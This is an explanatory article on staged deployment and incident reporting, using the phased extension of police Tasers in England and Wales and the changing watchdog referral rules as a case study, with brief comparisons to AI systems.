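# Staged deployment and incident reporting for risky technology: police Tasers and AI systems

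## What staged deployment and incident reporting are

Staged deployment means releasing a technology to a limited set of users, places or purposes, and deciding before each extension whether to go ahead. Incident reporting means recording harms, failures and near misses so that someone can act on them. British police forces have relied on both since 2003, when they began to carry the Taser, a pistol-shaped weapon that delivers electric shocks. They required a report after every use, whether or not anyone was harmed. Governments and companies now apply similar methods to AI systems, including police facial recognition, driverless cars and the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

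### How a conducted energy device works

Taser is a brand of conducted energy device (CED). The College of Policing's official guidance for officers, *Conducted energy devices (Taser)*, describes a CED as a "less lethal" weapon that temporarily incapacitates a person with an electrical current. The current interferes with the body's control of its muscles and causes intense pain.

When an officer fires a Taser, a cartridge at the front shoots out two probes, small darts that trail insulated wires back to the device. Both probes must lodge in skin or clothing for the person's body to complete a circuit between them. Short electrical pulses then run through the body and stimulate nerves near the probes, making the muscles contract whether the person wants them to or not. For the Taser 7, the manufacturer gives a rate of about 22 pulses a second, or roughly 110 over a standard five-second discharge.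 The rate appears in *Statement on the Medical Implications of the TASER 7* (2020), which the scientific committee SACMILL wrote for ministers before police adopted that model.

If a Taser's probes land too close together, the current may hurt someone without incapacitating them. SACMILL cites a 2012 experiment in which the probes had to be at least 23 centimetres apart to stop most people from advancing. Most models create that gap by firing the lower probe at a downward angle. The Taser X2's angle is 7 degrees, so the gap widens by about 12 centimetres with every metre of flight and reaches 23 centimetres at 1.9 metres. At closer range, an accurate shot may still fail. The newer Taser 10 has no fixed angle, because the officer aims and fires each probe separately.

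The five-second cycle is a default that an officer can cut short, repeat or extend. On the older X26, holding the trigger keeps the current flowing past five seconds, while later models require a separate action to extend it. The person may recover as soon as the current stops, so officers have to take control quickly.

In Britain, a Taser counts as used even if an officer only draws it in front of someone. The chief police officers' definition, recorded by SACMILL's predecessor, DOMILL (2005), already included this. The categories below follow the Home Office's *User guide to Police use of force statistics, England and Wales*.

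| Use | What the officer does | Discharge? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn | Takes the device out where a person could reasonably see this as a use of force | No |
| Aimed | Deliberately points it at a person | No |
| Red-dotted | Puts the laser dot on the person as a warning | No |
| Arced | Makes the device spark without aiming or firing it | No |
| Drive-stun | Presses it against the body and pulls the trigger, which causes pain but does not incapacitate | Yes |
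| Fired | Shoots the probes at the person | Yes |
| Angled drive-stun | Fires, then presses the device against the body to complete a circuit that the probes failed to make | Yes |

Home Office statisticians count only the highest category of use in each report, so an officer who draws a Taser, aims it, puts its red laser dot on someone and then fires appears only under "fired". Carrying a Taser in a holster does not count as a use, even though the sight of it may deter someone. A discharge does not always deliver a shock. SACMILL reported that one or both probes missed in 17.3 per cent of firings in a database of 2,820 cartridges that British officers had fired from the Taser X2.

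The basic classification of injuries comes from DOMILL (2002), the committee's advice to ministers before the first British trial. It separated harm from the current, harm from the probes and from falls, and harm from other causes in the same incident, such as a baton blow. Probes puncture the skin and can damage an eye or, if they go deep enough, an internal organ. The current can leave small burns. A person who loses control of their posture may fall and hit their head on the ground or on furniture.

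The possible effects on the heart are harder to determine. Pulses from probes in the chest may temporarily take over the heartbeat, which doctors call ventricular capture. Capture might then lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. SACMILL treated capture as a risk with every CED, and thought it most likely to lead to fibrillation in a diseased or drug-compromised heart. Current could also cause fibrillation directly in a healthy heart, but only if a probe came within an estimated 4 millimetres of the heart's outer wall.

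### Releasing a technology in stages

A gate is a condition that a user must meet before operating the technology, or that a deployment must meet before moving to its next stage. Common gates limit where people may use the technology, who may use it and what for. The plan for the first British Taser trial, of the M26 model, included all three. As DOMILL described it, only selected police forces would take part, only firearms officers would carry the device, and they would use it against threats of violence that might call for a gun or another weapon.

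A staged deployment can widen who may use a technology separately from what they may use it for. In September 2007 ten police forces began a further Taser trial, which DOMILL's *Statement on a review of the first year of operational use* (2008) assessed. The trial included specially trained officers who were not firearms officers, and it covered incidents where nobody had authorised firearms. Widening both the users and the uses at once may have been sensible policing, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a change in the injury figures could come from the new officers or from the new kind of incident.

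Some requirements remain after the trials end. A British officer still needs selection, training, accreditation and the chief officer's authorisation to carry a CED. The College of Policing requires at least 18 hours of initial training and six hours of refresher training a year. The authorisation lapses twelve months after the last training and assessment. It also covers only particular models, so an officer authorised to carry a Taser 7 is not automatically authorised to carry a Taser 10.

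A weapon that has passed its tests is still deployed in stages, mostly because tests cannot settle much. In 2002, government scientists collected more than 800 references for DOMILL, but the committee still judged the manufacturers' experimental evidence "not substantial". High-power devices like the M26 had been in use for about two years, and the field evidence included a manufacturer's database of just over 1,600 operational uses. If a grave injury happened once in every 10,000 uses, there would be about an 85 per cent chance that 1,600 uses included no case of it. DOMILL recommended more research on the heart but did not consider it essential to finish that research before the trial, so the trial became part of the testing.

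Police Tasers and AI systems are worth comparing because officials or companies approve both after limited tests, and the harms appear mainly in use. Developers test a model on a limited set of tasks, or a driverless car over a limited number of miles. After release, the model receives requests, and the car encounters streets and people, that the tests did not cover. Much then depends on who counts the harms and who can stop the technology from being used.

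### Four kinds of record

A use report is a record that the user must make after every use, whether or not anything went wrong. In England and Wales, each report covers one officer's use of force on one person. Officers with a newly introduced Taser model also fill in a special form within 24 hours, which SACMILL described as an early warning in case the device behaves unexpectedly. An incident report is due only when a defined harm, failure or near miss has occurred, so someone must first recognise that it has.

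A complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction with a police force by or on behalf of a member of the public, and it need not be in writing. This very broad definition comes from the *Statutory guidance on the police complaints system*, which the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, published as a revised draft in August 2026. The person the police acted against can complain about an officer's conduct, and so can a witness.

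A referral passes a case from the organisation that used the technology to an outside body that can investigate it. Police forces deal with most complaints themselves, as the IOPC's *Information for police* explains, but they must refer certain matters whether or not anyone has complained. These include deaths and serious injuries that contact with the police may have caused. "Serious injury" covers any fracture, deep cut, damage to an internal organ or impairment of a bodily function. The IOPC then decides whether the case needs an investigation and who should carry it out. In Scotland, every Taser discharge should go to the outside investigator, whether or not anyone is injured, so Scottish and English referral counts measure different things.

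An invented case shows how much these records can differ. Two officers answer a call about a man shouting on the steps of a block of flats. One draws her Taser. The other draws a Taser, aims it, puts the laser sight's red dot on the man and fires, and he falls down the steps and breaks his wrist.

If everybody follows the rules, the event enters all four records. Both officers file use reports, hers under "drawn" and his under "fired". If both record that the man went to hospital, the national figures will count his hospitalisation twice. The wrist fracture is a serious injury, so the force refers the case to the IOPC. If the IOPC investigates independently, it must also tell the government's medical committee; otherwise the force must. This amounts to an incident report. A neighbour who watched from her window also complains.

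Suppose the shot, the fall and the fracture are the same, but the man gets up and insists that he is fine, and the officers let him go. It is a busy night, and neither officer fills in a form. Two days later a hospital finds the fracture. The man tells the nurse that he fell, and he does not complain because he doubts that anyone would listen. The force never learns of the injury, so it makes no incident report and no referral. The device logs each pull of the trigger, so a technician who compared the log with the forms would still find an unreported shot. There may be no record that the other officer drew her Taser, because she did not fire it.

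An incident record with no entries can mean that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them, and the record alone is not enough to tell which. From April 2017, national police guidance required forces to tell SACMILL whenever a severe injury or death occurred and officers had used a CED or a baton gun. (The guidance called this a "referral", though SACMILL gives advice and does not investigate.) By July 2020 the committee had received no referrals. It recommended adding the requirement to officers' training to make them more aware of it.

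### Rates and triggers

A count of injuries, the numerator, means little until it is divided by a denominator, such as the number of uses, people, miles or conversations. Suppose a police force records ten Taser injuries in a year. Its officers discharged the device 50 times and used it, in the broad British sense, 500 times. They carried it on 20,000 shifts in a city of 200,000 people. The rate is then one injury per five discharges, 50 uses, 2,000 shifts or 20,000 residents.

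All of these calculations are correct, and which one to prefer depends on exposure, the amount of activity in which the harm could have occurred. Probes can wound someone only when an officer fires them, so for probe wounds the number of discharges is close to the real exposure. Adding the 450 occasions when officers only drew, aimed, red-dotted or arced the device dilutes the rate. Suppose that next year officers draw twice as readily, with 1,000 uses but still 50 discharges and ten injuries. The injury rate per use halves, although a shock is exactly as dangerous as before. However, counting only discharges leaves out every confrontation that ended when the officer drew the weapon, and police forces can fairly reply that ending those confrontations is part of what the device does.

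An escalation trigger is a rule, set in advance, that an event of a given severity or a given rate of events leads to outside review, restriction or withdrawal. Compulsory referral after a single serious injury is one example. A trigger based on rates might require a police force to stop issuing Tasers to new officers once more than 3% of discharges lead to a hospital admission. Choosing that threshold, and telling a real rise from chance, takes some statistics. The rule is set in advance because otherwise people who have already bought the equipment and trained the staff will decide, after the fact, how much harm is too much.

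In 2002, DOMILL asked for an account of every use at the end of the trial or after six months, whichever came first. It also asked to be told "as soon as practical" of any life-threatening, unexpected or potentially disabling injury from the current, the probes or a fall. The first request covered slow patterns and the second covered sudden events, but there was no rule about what would happen to the trial after such an injury was reported. The advice on the Taser 7 eighteen years later has a similar gap. SACMILL considered it essential that any "significant deviation" from its medical predictions lead to a revised statement, but it put no figure on "significant". Since the committee only advises, a revised statement would not by itself take any device out of service.

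## How England and Wales extended Tasers from firearms officers to trained volunteers

Between 2003 and 2022 the Home Office widened access to the Taser seven times. The police chiefs' national body usually asked for each change, the medical committee advised on it, and the Home Secretary or a junior minister decided. Chief constables then chose how many of their officers would carry the weapon.

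| From | Who gained access | At what incidents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | Firearms officers in five forces | Those where a commander had authorised firearms |
| September 2004 | Firearms officers in all forces | The same |
| July 2007 | Firearms officers in all forces | Also those without a firearms authority, if officers faced violence or threats so severe that they would need to use force |
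| September 2007 | Specially trained officers in ten forces | Severe violence or threats, without a firearms authority |
| December 2008 | Specially trained officers in all forces | The same |
| February 2019 | Selected student officers | As for other trained officers |
| May 2022 | Special constables, who are part-time and unpaid | As for other trained officers |

### The five-force trial

In its advice of December 2002, DOMILL judged the risk of life-threatening or serious injury from the M26 to be "very low". It was less confident in this judgement than in its view of older, weaker Tasers, partly because so little was known about how the higher current might affect a vulnerable heart. Police often confronted vulnerable people with the M26; in two North American surveys, more than half of those confronted were impaired by alcohol, drugs or mental illness.

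The Home Secretary approved a Taser trial on 30 January 2003, which began on 21 April in Lincolnshire, London, Northamptonshire, North Wales and the Thames Valley. Only firearms officers took part, and they had to have conventional guns with them. The Police Foundation (2017), a think tank, explains that British officers receive guns for an incident only if there is reason to believe they may face someone who is armed, can quickly reach a weapon or is otherwise too dangerous to restrain safely without a gun.

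The five forces paid the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to evaluate the trial, as DOMILL noted in its *Second statement on the medical implications of the use of the M26* (2004). The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *The PSNI's Proposed Introduction of Taser*, in which the board's human rights advisers considered whether the Police Service of Northern Ireland should adopt the weapon, describes the results in detail. PwC analysed 58 uses. Officers fired the probes 14 times, once at a dog, and drive-stunned twice. Most uses were spontaneous. More than 40 per cent of the incidents involved a knife and more than 30 per cent a gun. Police arrested the person in 95 per cent of cases.

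PwC concluded that the Taser had helped to stop incidents from escalating until officers needed lethal force. It had little evidence of what would have happened without the Taser, because it relied on forms that officers had filled in and on interviews with officers from the same five forces. Its terms of reference excluded medical assessment, and it did not judge whether officers had been right to deploy the Taser in particular incidents. In a separate PwC public opinion survey, 63 per cent of people did not know what a Taser was and 71 per cent did not know that the trial was happening.

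The Northern Irish advisers also noticed a tension between the main finding and the reason for the trial. ACPO, the Association of Chief Police Officers, had justified the trial by situations in which an officer might have to shoot. If the Taser was keeping incidents from reaching that point, officers must have been using it earlier, against people they could not yet lawfully have shot. The trial policy permitted this, since it controlled when officers could bring a Taser to an incident but limited its use there much less tightly. Many officers wanted to go further and told PwC that the weapon should not depend on a firearms authority. Some suggested using it on domestic violence calls.

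### Firearms officers in every force

In 2004 ACPO asked for firearms officers in every force to have the Taser, and for the five trial forces to test it with specialist units at incidents where nobody had authorised firearms. Ministers granted only the first request. Home Office minister Caroline Flint (2004) told Parliament on 15 September that chief officers throughout England and Wales could now deploy the M26 Taser "in the same strictly limited circumstances" as in the trial.

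DOMILL had read a synopsis of every incident in the trial, along with some of the doctors' assessments, and found no injury that was life-threatening, unexpected or potentially disabling. The heart research it had recommended in 2002 was still incomplete. Government scientists had tested seven recreational drugs on heart fibres from sheep, and the effects of two of them, ecstasy and PCP, suggested a greater risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. But the computer model of current flowing through the body had run into setbacks, so the experiments on beating hearts had not started. DOMILL repeated that the extension did not need to wait for those experiments.

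In March 2005, six months after the extension, the scientists reported their tests on isolated guinea-pig hearts. They thought a Taser was unlikely to disturb the heart's rhythm directly, but could not rule out that drugs or heart disease would make this more likely. A worse result would have come too late to prevent the extension. The Home Secretary approved a newer model, the X26, the same month.

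By February 2007 police in England, Scotland and Wales had used Tasers 624 times and fired them on 242 occasions. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's advisers read summaries of 155 discharges up to May 2006. Almost a third of the people shocked had a recorded mental illness or mental health problem, and over a fifth of the incidents involved actual or threatened self-harm or suicide.

### Officers without guns

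ACPO renewed its request for specially trained units, and DOMILL responded in its *Statement on the medical implications of M26 and X26 Taser use* (2007). The committee had reviewed the draft rules, the training and the criteria for choosing officers. It had also reviewed the Taser Evaluation Forms, which officers completed after each use, for nearly all uses from April 2004 to December 2006. These covered more than 200 people who had received a shock, with no unexpected injuries. Doctors' reports existed for only a few, and DOMILL summarised only the "available (legible)" ones.

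ACPO advised that more people would face a Taser, but that the proportions who were children, drunk or on drugs should not change. DOMILL still called a quarterly review of the forms "essential" and asked for immediate notice of any moderate or serious injury, a lower threshold than it had set in 2002. It also wanted each form to state which policy the officer had used the weapon under. It was particularly worried about children, because experiments on pigs had found a smaller margin of safety for the heart at lower body weights.

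Hansard's *Written Statements* (2008) sets out two changes that the Home Secretary approved in July 2007. From 20 July, firearms officers throughout England and Wales could use Tasers without a firearms authority. From 1 September, ten forces could also try issuing them to specially trained units of officers who did not carry guns. Just before that trial began, Amnesty International objected in *Tasers* that police had until then used the weapon only as an alternative to lethal force. The objection overlooks the earlier uses that the Northern Irish advisers had noticed, but officers could now take a Taser to a dangerous incident that did not meet the test for issuing guns.

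The first Taser users outside the firearms units were specialists rather than ordinary patrol officers. Avon and Somerset picked 30 people, all from support groups that dealt with conflict and violent offenders, according to Personnel Today's *Shock tactics pilot scheme to train up Somerset and Avon police*. London joined in December through its Territorial Support Group, with at most 18 additional Tasers for the whole city, as ChiswickW4's *Met Police Join National Taser Pilot* (2007) reported. By the end of November the new units had used the Taser only 16 times, while firearms officers had used it 163 times outside a firearms authority. The policing minister gave these figures, quoted in a BBC article archived as News Sniffer's *Tasers used 163 times in 4 months*.

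### The review of 2007–08

DOMILL reviewed the results in November 2008. Its figures cover 20 July 2007 to 31 August 2008, a slightly longer period than the trial, and include both the new units and firearms officers.

| | Outside a firearms authority | Within a firearms authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People facing any use | 1,313 | 617 | 1,930 |
| People fired at | 300 (23%) | 222 (36%) | 522 |
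| People drive-stunned | 55 (4%) | 16 (3%) | 71 |

A few people appear in both of the lower rows. Officers fired in a smaller share of the cases outside a firearms authority. This may be because the threats were milder and people gave in sooner, or because officers drew Tasers more readily, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

DOMILL attributed no recorded serious medical event to the current. The other injuries were mainly the expected probe wounds and contact marks, and minor head and body injuries from falls. Twenty-four of the people shocked were under 18. Thirteen were shocked only by fired probes, seven only by a drive-stun, and four by both. None of the 24 had a reported head injury from a fall, although the upper probe hit the neck in two cases. The number of under-18s had risen sharply from the ten DOMILL counted in all British cases up to December 2006, but their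 share of everyone shocked had stayed at around one in twenty, roughly as ACPO had predicted.

These results depend on the accuracy of forms filled in by police officers. For each incident, an officer estimated the person's age, height and build, noted any known or suspected drink, drugs or illness, and described where the probes had landed and what injuries the person had. Officers can see a probe in someone's arm or blood on a forehead, but they may well miss a slow bleed inside the skull, or a heart problem that begins after the person has left custody. Doctors' assessments from custody existed for only some of the incidents. DOMILL recommended that police guidance re-emphasise that everyone subjected to a Taser discharge needed a doctor's examination once in custody, which suggests that this may not always have happened.

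Another gap in the published review is that DOMILL received separate figures for firearms officers and the new units, but combined all uses outside a firearms authority into a single total of 1,313. The new units probably accounted for well under half of these. *Taser use soaring among officers* (Welman, 2008) reported that they had made 411 uses and 57 discharges in the first nine months. At the latest quarter's rate, they would have reached about 570 uses over the full year. 4NI's *Home Office reveal rising Taser gun use figures* reported that Northumbria alone had made 25 of the discharges. The evidence on the officers the trial was meant to test therefore covered considerably fewer uses than the published total, and much of it came from one force.

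### How much risk a clean record can rule out

When a run of cases includes no serious event, the risk may still be above zero, and statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how large it could be. Suppose that everyone fired at has the same chance, p, of a serious event, independently of the others. The chance that none of n people has one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any higher risk would make it even less likely that no serious event occurred.

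Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

With 522 people fired at and no serious event, the upper limit on the risk is 3/522, or about 0.6 per cent. British police have made far more discharges in recent years than in the trial, and at 2,557 a year, a 0.6 per cent risk would produce about 15 serious events annually. The true number could be much lower, because the trial's record is also what one would expect if the current almost never caused serious harm. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 people fired at without a serious event. The 2003 trial could rule out very little, because officers fired at or drive-stunned at most 15 people, which gives an upper limit of 18 per cent under the exact formula.

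The calculation makes several assumptions, some safer than others:

- Every serious event reached the record and DOMILL attributed it correctly. This is the weakest assumption, given who filled in the forms. If officers and doctors caught only half of such events, the ceiling would double to about 1.1 per cent, or 29 events a year.
- The risk has stayed the same. The 522 people faced an M26 or an X26, mostly fired by firearms officers or hand-picked specialists. Later models, officers and targets may differ.
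- Being fired at is a fair measure of exposure. Some probes miss, so fewer than 522 people received a full shock. If probes miss about as often today, the error largely cancels out when the rate is applied to modern discharges. Adding the 71 people drive-stunned would lower the ceiling only slightly, to about 0.5 per cent.

The ceiling also covers only harm from the current. The risk from falls has to be calculated separately, and DOMILL cited two reported deaths in the United States from head injuries after Taser-induced falls. The committee based its verdict of "very low" risk on the earlier British cases, laboratory work and operational reports from other countries, as well as these 522 people. But someone who knew only that a year-long trial had produced no serious event from the current could easily overestimate what the trial had settled.

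### National extension

On 24 November 2008, Home Secretary Jacqui Smith allowed every police force in England and Wales to give Tasers to specially trained units from 1 December. According to Hansard, she had considered DOMILL's review, dated 7 November, and reports on the trial from ACPO and the Home Office's scientists. The government offered to fund up to 10,000 Tasers. The Birmingham Post put the cost at £8 million and said the money could equip up to 30,000 response officers, who would presumably share the devices between shifts.

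The Home Office's *Figures on the Reported and Recorded Uses of Taser by Police Forces* (2011) shows that use by the new units then rose from 177 in April–June 2009 to 801 in January–March 2010. Their share of all Taser use in England and Wales rose from 30 to 63 per cent over the same period. Within about 16 months of the national extension, most uses came from a group that had supplied a minority of the trial evidence. Even this larger record was geographically uneven, because Northumbria and London accounted for 48 per cent of the units' Taser uses since September 2007.

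In the first quarter of 2010, the new users fired in 17 per cent of their Taser uses, compared with 23 per cent for everyone else, so the early figures do not suggest that they were too quick to fire. As with the trial, though, the lower rate could reflect milder incidents or a greater readiness to draw the Taser as easily as restraint.

### Selected volunteers

By 2015 police chiefs were presenting the selection of officers as itself a safeguard. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC, 2015), which had taken over from ACPO, set out the requirements in a statement by Neil Basu, its lead on less-lethal weapons. Officers had to volunteer and have experience on the street before they could train. Senior officers then selected them for their ability and good conduct record. Training took three days and included classroom work, practical exercises and weapons handling. A supervisor had to examine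 every use of the device, even if the officer had only drawn it.

Basu spoke three days after an inquest jury found that the stress of a Taser discharge and restraint had contributed to the death of a young man, Jordon Begley. Basu promised to seek an independent review of the medical evidence. The police watchdog had recently stopped requiring forces to refer every Taser complaint to it, which Basu took as a sign of confidence in the police's own procedures.

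Selecting officers this way is sensible, but it limits the conclusions that the results support. Suppose that selected officers seriously injure one person in every 100 discharges, and that excluded officers would injure three. If a force relaxes its selection criteria until each group makes half of the discharges, its injury rate doubles to two in 100, even though the device and the course are the same and no officer has become more careless.

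The British reviews did not compare selected officers with unselected ones, so they cannot show the size of the selection effect, or even its direction. Volunteers might be calmer under pressure than their colleagues, but they might also be keener to use the weapon. Their work may differ too, since a support group trained for violence usually arrives in numbers, while a patrol officer may be alone and know very little about the situation. Officers in a trial also know that a national committee will read their forms. There are good reasons to expect better results in a trial than in a later, wider deployment, but how much better is a guess.

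### New recruits and special constables

In January 2016 chief constables rejected a call from the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, to give a Taser to every officer who wanted one. They said in the NPCC's *Proportionate approach to the number of Taser trained officers* (2016) that the threat did not justify such a rollout and that it could challenge policing by consent. Recruits on probation and special constables would also have to wait, although the chiefs asked the College of Policing to review that decision.

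Two years later the chiefs changed their minds about recruits. The NPCC's *Chiefs to pursue options for probationers to carry Taser* (2018) argued that probationers answer the same calls as everyone else and that many bring relevant skills from earlier careers, so ability should count for more than time served. This is a reasonable argument about fairness and safety on patrol, and time served is a crude measure of judgement. But the earlier users had been selected partly on time served, so their record could not show how recruits would do.

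The Home Secretary agreed on 28 February 2019 that selected student officers could carry Tasers. Policing minister Nick Hurd (2019), in *Written Statements*, listed the chiefs' request, the College of Policing's selection framework and the views of the medical committee, by then called SACMILL, as having informed the decision. He did not list a trial. According to Police Professional's *Selected student police officers to be issued Tasers*, student officers had to be fit for independent patrol, show that they had managed conflict successfully and review any use of the Taser with a supervisor. The training and the pass standard stayed the same.

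Hurd also expected forces to monitor the effects, "including local consideration of injury data". In 2007 DOMILL had insisted on a national review every quarter. Local monitoring is much worse at detecting rare harms. If a force's student officers discharged Tasers at 60 people in a year and seriously injured none, then by the rule of three the force could rule out only a risk of serious injury above about 5 per cent.

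Later in 2019 the Home Office offered forces £10 million, enough for perhaps 10,000 more officers to carry Tasers. Officers still had to volunteer for the training, and chief constables still set the numbers. In May 2022 Home Secretary Priti Patel approved Tasers for special constables, provided they completed the same training as regular officers and their chief constable authorised them, The Independent reported. British Transport Police, which had 270 of these volunteers, was the first force to give them Tasers, according to Police Professional's *BTP first force to give Tasers to Special Constables*. The force argued that they often worked in remote places, far from backup.

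## Complaints to the police watchdog and the changing rules for referral

While ministers widened access to the Taser, the police watchdog kept changing which Taser cases it wanted forces to refer. The watchdog was called the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC) until January 2018, when it became the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC). The first four rules in the table below come from an IPCC press release, which WiredGov reproduced as *IPCC review of Taser use and complaints published* (2014).

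| From | What the watchdog asked forces to refer |
|---|---|
| At first | Every Taser discharge |
| May 2005 | Deaths and serious injuries |
| 2007 | Also every complaint about Tasers, in the ten forces trying them with officers who did not carry guns |
| 2009 | Also every complaint about Tasers, in all forces |
| By July 2015 | Deaths and serious injuries, and only those complaints serious enough to meet the general rules for referral |
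| May 2022 | Also discharges on under-18s that had led to a complaint or a sign of misconduct, for a six-month review |
| August 2023 | No change to the compulsory criteria after that review |

The press release doesn't explain the early changes, but their timing suggests some reasons. By May 2005, firearms officers in every force had been able to carry Tasers for eight months, so the original rule would have brought in more and more cases, many involving only minor wounds. But that rule had applied whether or not anyone was badly hurt or complained, and compliance was fairly easy to check because Tasers log each discharge. After the change, the watchdog might never hear about an officer who fired without good reason but caused no serious injury.

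The 2007 and 2009 rules again required forces to refer some of those cases, as officers without guns began to use Tasers. But the 2007 rule did not require the other forces to refer every complaint, even though their firearms officers could also use Tasers without a firearms authority from July 2007.

In 2015 the IPCC stopped requiring forces to refer every Taser complaint. Basu, the police chiefs' lead on less-lethal weapons, saw the decision as a sign of confidence in police procedures and credited forces' work to make Taser use transparent and proportionate, according to the NPCC. A year earlier, the IPCC had shown less sign of that confidence. It had upheld a third of appeals against forces' findings because too many forces accepted an officer's justification at face value, according to Channel 4 News' *Are the police using Tasers too much?* In some cases the officer had pointed the Taser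 at a person who posed no threat. Under the new rule, the watchdog would see many complaints of this kind only if the force chose to refer them or the complainant appealed.

Even compulsory referral did not guarantee an outside investigation, because the watchdog could return a case to the force. The Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *IPCC Investigations*, for example, lists a compulsory referral about a Taser deployment in October 2014 that the force investigated itself.

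### Complaint rates from 2009 to 2013

The 2009 rule makes it possible to compare complaints with Taser use across England and Wales. The Justice Gap's *Watchdog warns police to resist ‘mission creep’ over Taser use* gives the numbers of uses and complaints from the IPCC's 2014 review. The IPCC's *Learning the Lessons* (2014), a bulletin for police forces, gives the increase in firings.

| | 2009 | 2013 | Change |
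|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 3,128 | 10,380 | +232% |
| Complaints | 44 | 137 | +211% |
| Complaints per 1,000 uses | 14.1 | 13.2 | −6% |
| Firings | – | – | +139% |
| Complaints per firing | – | – | +30% |

The last figure is the growth in complaints (3.11 times) divided by the growth in firings (2.39 times). Complaints per use fell while complaints per firing rose, because officers were drawing, aiming or red-dotting the Taser more often per firing. Neither denominator is obviously right, since people can complain about having a Taser pointed at them as well as about being shocked.

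The changes are also small enough to be due to chance. If complaints arise independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two years' rates is √(1/44 + 1/137), or about 0.17. The 95 per cent range for the change in complaints per use then runs from a fall of a third to a rise of a third. For complaints per firing, it runs from a 7 per cent fall to an 83 per cent rise.

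The counts are also uncertain. Irwin Mitchell's *IPCC raises concerns over close range Taser usage*, a law firm's summary of the IPCC's findings, gives 154 complaints for 2013 instead of 137. With 154 complaints, and the 2009 count still at 44, complaints per use rose by 5 per cent and complaints per firing by 46 per cent. The number of firings may also have grown by more than 139 per cent. A Home Office breakdown of Taser use by type in 2013 covers only 8,923 of the 10,380 uses. If the IPCC took its firings from that breakdown, and officers fired in the same share of the missing cases, firings rose by about 178 per cent. Complaints per firing then rose by only 12 per cent, using the count of 137 complaints. The 2009 complaint count may also be too low, because the duty to refer every complaint began that year.

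All this makes it hard to conclude more than that complaints grew roughly in line with use. Wider distribution of Tasers probably explains much of the growth in both. The Home Office's *Police use of Taser statistics, England and Wales, 2015* notes that 2013 was the first year in which all 43 forces had completed the rollout to specially trained units.

### Staffordshire's high use and low discharge rate

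The IPCC's 2014 review also compared Taser uses per 100 officers across forces. Staffordshire had the highest rate in 2013, with 33, while Dyfed-Powys and the City of London each had only two. The IPCC saw no obvious explanation for the differences and said it would look into them with forces.

Staffordshire's elected police and crime commissioner, Matthew Ellis, asked a panel of eight members of the public to examine the figures. The panel found that officers had discharged the Taser in 71 of 619 uses, or 11 per cent, one of the lowest proportions in the country. In his office's *Independent report on taser use published*, Ellis called the IPCC's picture misleading because it did not distinguish drawing a Taser as a deterrent from discharging it. He also said the force had a lower rate of complaints than most.

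Ellis was right that a force with many uses may have few discharges per use, but it can still have many discharges per officer. If the 619 uses cover the same period as the IPCC's figure, Staffordshire had about 3.8 discharges per 100 officers. Dyfed-Powys and the City of London would each have had at most two per 100 officers, even if every use had been a discharge. Nationally, about 20 per cent of uses in 2013 were discharges. At that proportion, a force would have needed only 19 uses per 100 officers to match Staffordshire's discharge rate.

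Whether Staffordshire's officers were preventing violence or drawing their Tasers too readily depends on what was happening when they drew them. Amnesty International UK's *Tasers increased use over last five years highlights need tighter control* called the national statistics "not fit for purpose" because they gave no information about those circumstances.

### Why people may not complain

In 2013 there was about one complaint for every 76 Taser uses. Many people who faced a Taser would have had nothing to complain about, but others may have had good reason to complain and not done so.

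Some people cannot follow what is happening when police use a Taser on them. Drink or drugs were a factor in just over half of the Taser cases the IOPC later reviewed, and mental health problems were common. A person in severe pain is unlikely to know whether the current lasted five seconds or eight, or that the difference might matter. People facing criminal charges may fear that a complaint will make things worse, and police arrest most of the people they use Tasers on (95 per cent in the 2003 trial). A child may need an adult's help to complain. People who only had a Taser pointed at them have no wound to show and may decide complaining is not worth the trouble.

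They may also doubt that the police will investigate themselves fairly. Forces' own professional standards departments handle most Taser complaints, and the IPCC's record on appeals gives that doubt some support.

Complaints can also overstate misconduct. The IPCC found that officers often saw the Taser as one of the lowest forms of force, while the public saw it as a high level of force. A person may therefore complain about a Taser use that followed every rule.

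Changes in people's willingness to complain can look like changes in police behaviour. If 10 per cent of people with a grievance about being fired at complained in 2009, and 13 per cent did in 2013, complaints per firing would rise by 30 per cent with no change in how officers behaved.

### The death of Jordon Begley

Police forces refer deaths after police contact to the watchdog whether or not anyone complains. On 10 July 2013 Dorothy Begley called the police to her home in Manchester. She said that her son Jordon, 23, had a knife and wanted to go out fighting after neighbours accused him of stealing. IOPC's *Jordan Begley* (2018) sets out what the officers said happened next. Jordon Begley, who was drunk, became angry indoors, shouted at them to leave and approached PC Terence Donnelly, who fired a Taser. Other officers restrained Begley, and one struck him twice before they handcuffed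 him. He soon had trouble breathing and died that evening. The watchdog received the referral the next day.

In April 2014 the IPCC concluded that none of the officers had a case to answer for misconduct. But in July 2015 the inquest jury found that the stress of the discharge and the restraint had contributed to Begley's death. The jurors also said that Donnelly had unreasonably held the trigger for eight seconds, as International Business Times UK's *Manchester* reported. The IPCC then asked the High Court to quash the April 2014 decision. The court did so in November 2016, and the IPCC investigated again.

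The second investigation accepted that Donnelly honestly believed Begley might have a knife, although Begley did not have one. The IOPC found no case to answer over Donnelly's decision to fire, but found a case to answer for misconduct because he continued the discharge beyond the standard five seconds. Donnelly had resigned in March 2018, so no disciplinary action followed. Donnelly said that Begley had put his hands in his pockets as he approached, but Greater Manchester Police had mistakenly destroyed Begley's jogging bottoms before the inquest, so nobody could check whether they had pockets.

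The pathologist thought that stress had most likely disturbed the rhythm of Begley's heart. The possible sources she listed were his drunkenness, the dispute, the arrival of the police, the Taser discharge and the restraint. She could not measure how much each contributed, and recommended recording the cause of death as "unascertained". This is compatible with the jury's verdict, since a factor can contribute to a death without being enough to cause it alone.

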